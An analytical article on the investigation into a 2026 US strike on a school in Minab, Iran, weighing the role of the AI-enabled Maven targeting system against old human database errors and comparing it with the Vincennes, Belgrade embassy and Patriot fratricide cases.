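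President Trump at first blamed Iran. South China Morning Post's *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war's first day* (2026) reports that in June he was still casting doubt on American responsibility. He has since accepted that old intelligence or a wartime mistake may have been the cause, though he questions the public evidence.

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Later that month, Kaine asked what procedure analysts have for reporting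 a doubtful target and what happens after they do. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

Those elections took place on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November, and on 4 December Kalaycı could cite only preliminary findings. The UN mission has cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

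### The dispute over the part played by AI

Albergotti's sources in March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. In their view, AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that the military had identified long before. The officials who briefed the New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

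Bloomberg gave a different account in September. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises it as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg attributed this account to officials familiar with the investigation, and also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target.

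These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because people could have created the false record and software could then have helped carry it forward. Even if Maven recommended the site, it might have been attacked without that recommendation, since the record placed it inside a naval base that commanders wanted to destroy anyway. The software may still have contributed even if the original mistake was old and human, because an entry that has been in a database for ten years may look recently checked when it appears in a ranked list of recommendations.

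Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven uses. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither report shows whether Claude processed anything about this building.

Former general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is probably right, but it does not show how far that person relied on Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each package. He added that small design flaws can have large effects when software does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations.

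The most useful evidence would be this target's history. If a dated list from before the war already marked the building for the first day, and planners kept it there without Maven's ranking, AI contributed little to its selection. Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists, which fits that version. If the building was one of thousands of possible sites and moved onto the first day's list because Maven recommended it, Bloomberg's version would be much stronger.

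Investigators would also need to know what the reviewers saw and did. Maven's logs might show whether the screen displayed the age of the record and the warning, whether anyone opened the imagery, and for how long. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 reviewers had each worked 24 hours on those targets over the two preceding days, they would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five reviewers would have had only about seven. Investigators would have to use interviews to establish whether anyone skipped a check because they assumed the software had already made it. They could then look at targets that staff prepared without Maven to see whether reviewers examined those more carefully.

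On present evidence, the original error looks human. The stronger case against AI concerns the pace of the campaign and how much the reviewers relied on the system. Bloomberg's sources could draw on a finished investigation, while Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But both groups were anonymous, and officials may prefer an explanation that blames another office or a machine.

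### Changes to targeting since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Analysts also receive more information from public sources, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

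There is a good case for using AI this way. Reuters found public information about the school even in Iranian business listings. Software could search such listings, public maps and newer satellite pictures for every target on a list, which a small staff could not do in the days before a war. The search would also add evidence from outside the target record. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 sound targets, analysts would have 50 false alarms to clear, which would take ten hours at 12 minutes each. That seems worth the time if the check also finds one school.

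The main weakness is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and nobody updates the database entry, another command or program can still receive the old label. The 2019 note failed in much the same way, because the correction and the targeting data were in different systems.

Public sources can be incomplete or false. A village school may have no listing at all, and an analyst may be reassured when the software raises no flag. Iran could also list a barracks as a school on a public map. If this happened often, American analysts would start to discount such listings, including the true ones. The software should therefore send any conflict to a person, with the evidence attached, instead of removing the target itself. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

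Flags also achieve little if commanders can ignore them without giving a reason. If CNN's report is accurate, the warnings before the Minab strike failed for this reason. A stricter rule could bar strikes on any flagged target until a named person records newer evidence about it. Checking a recent image takes about an hour, and the delay would sometimes let a real target escape. That risk is greater for a truck-mounted missile launcher than for a building.

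Some critics doubt that better software and a human approver will be enough. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, proposes a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks. He considers checking the results of strikes afterwards the most important step. He added that militaries rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do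 not get them.

The changes to Maven seem worthwhile as an extra check, but they are a poor substitute for maintaining the database. It is hard to judge how well they work without a published test. The developers could run the new version on old target records whose true status is now known and count how many of the incorrect records it flags. They should leave Minab out of the score, since they presumably designed the changes with that case in mind.

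### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US, in one case along with Britain, has published official findings on three earlier errors, and these give a firmer account than the press reports on Minab. The deadliest error was in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One had also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

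The sensors were therefore mostly right, and people introduced the false data when they read and relayed the sensors' output. According to the inquiry, an operator likely saw the military code because he had left his equipment set to question aircraft at the range of Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner had flown on. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground there could then have seemed to come from the airliner. In data fusion terms, he would have assigned a genuine report to the wrong track.

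The captain saw a symbol approaching on a large screen that did not show altitude. Other crew members could read the altitude on smaller displays, but had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat. Reading two altitudes aloud from the display, several seconds apart, could have exposed the mistake. The inquiry recommended changes to the displays, including a way to show altitude on the large screen.

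O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That is fair, but it leaves out the display, which required people under attack to do an extra calculation. Better data would not have helped much, because the ship already had the data it needed.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, about 300 metres away, as the target. George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the error to Congress, and the diplomat Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government a similar account. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

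According to those accounts, the CIA had the correct street address of the arms agency but not its exact position. An officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, using a land navigation method unsuitable for aiming bombs. The estimated position was that of the embassy.

The next check failed because of another old record. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the no-strike databases still had its former address, so staff found no conflict when they checked the target against them. The maps did not show the embassy at its new site either. Reviewers saw a named military headquarters with precise coordinates, which hid the fact that the location was a guess, and the bomber's crew had no way to detect the error.

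The Oman Observer article recalls that military planners assumed the intelligence agency had verified the site. One intelligence officer doubted the location and said so before the strike, but it went ahead. Checking a current city map or asking a diplomat who had visited the embassy could have prevented it. Tenet told Congress that "Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because staff were spread thin. Much the same explanation would fit Minab 27 years later.

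### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado and killed its crew of two, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. The battery tried to identify the aircraft electronically, but the Tornado's identification equipment did not reply, probably because of a fault. The battery also lacked codes for another identification mode and had incomplete communications with the wider air-defence network.

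The software labelled the Tornado as a missile, so the crew saw what looked like a missile coming towards them and had very little time to act. They had neither the Tornado's identification reply nor the wider air picture, and relied on the label instead. A working network link could have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning on that route. Classification criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons might have prevented the wrong label.

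The Patriot system mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the heavy reliance on automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software, and called for more operator oversight.

According to the same review, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting and the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Most case reports don't give such a figure. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. A crew trained mainly on real attacks could easily come to expect almost every alarm to be real.

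### What the cases cannot show

Case reports cannot give an error rate, even when the number of strikes is known. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that Maven supported nearly all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If the Minab strike were the only one based on a wrong record, the error rate would be below 0.01%. But that strike became known because it killed so many children and because anyone could compare satellite pictures of the site. A strike on an empty warehouse because of an outdated record might leave no victims to identify and lead to no inquiry, so the true number of errors could be one or several hundred.

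Case reports also do not show how often checks succeed. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the target list had anyone identified it as a school. Planners may have removed dozens of other schools this way, but those removals do not become case reports. Neither Minab nor a long period without a known disaster is enough to judge how well the reviews work.

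Hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were. The analyst's note from 2019 now stands out because it was correct. To judge whether ignoring it was unreasonable, an investigator would have to know how many similar notes analysts wrote and how many were wrong. The cases are also skewed toward American and British errors, which are easier to study than those of armed forces that publish no inquiries.

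Comparisons across many strikes avoid some of these problems. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed US strikes in Somalia from the early period of military AI. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased after its introduction. This is evidence against the promise that AI will make strikes safer, but it does not establish that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

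An audit could measure the error rate more directly. If independent auditors drew 300 of the 13,500 strikes at random and found no wrong target record, the error rate would probably be below 1%. To test how well its reviewers catch errors, Central Command could plant known errors in a training exercise, such as 50 schools still listed as barracks, and count how many the reviewers remove.
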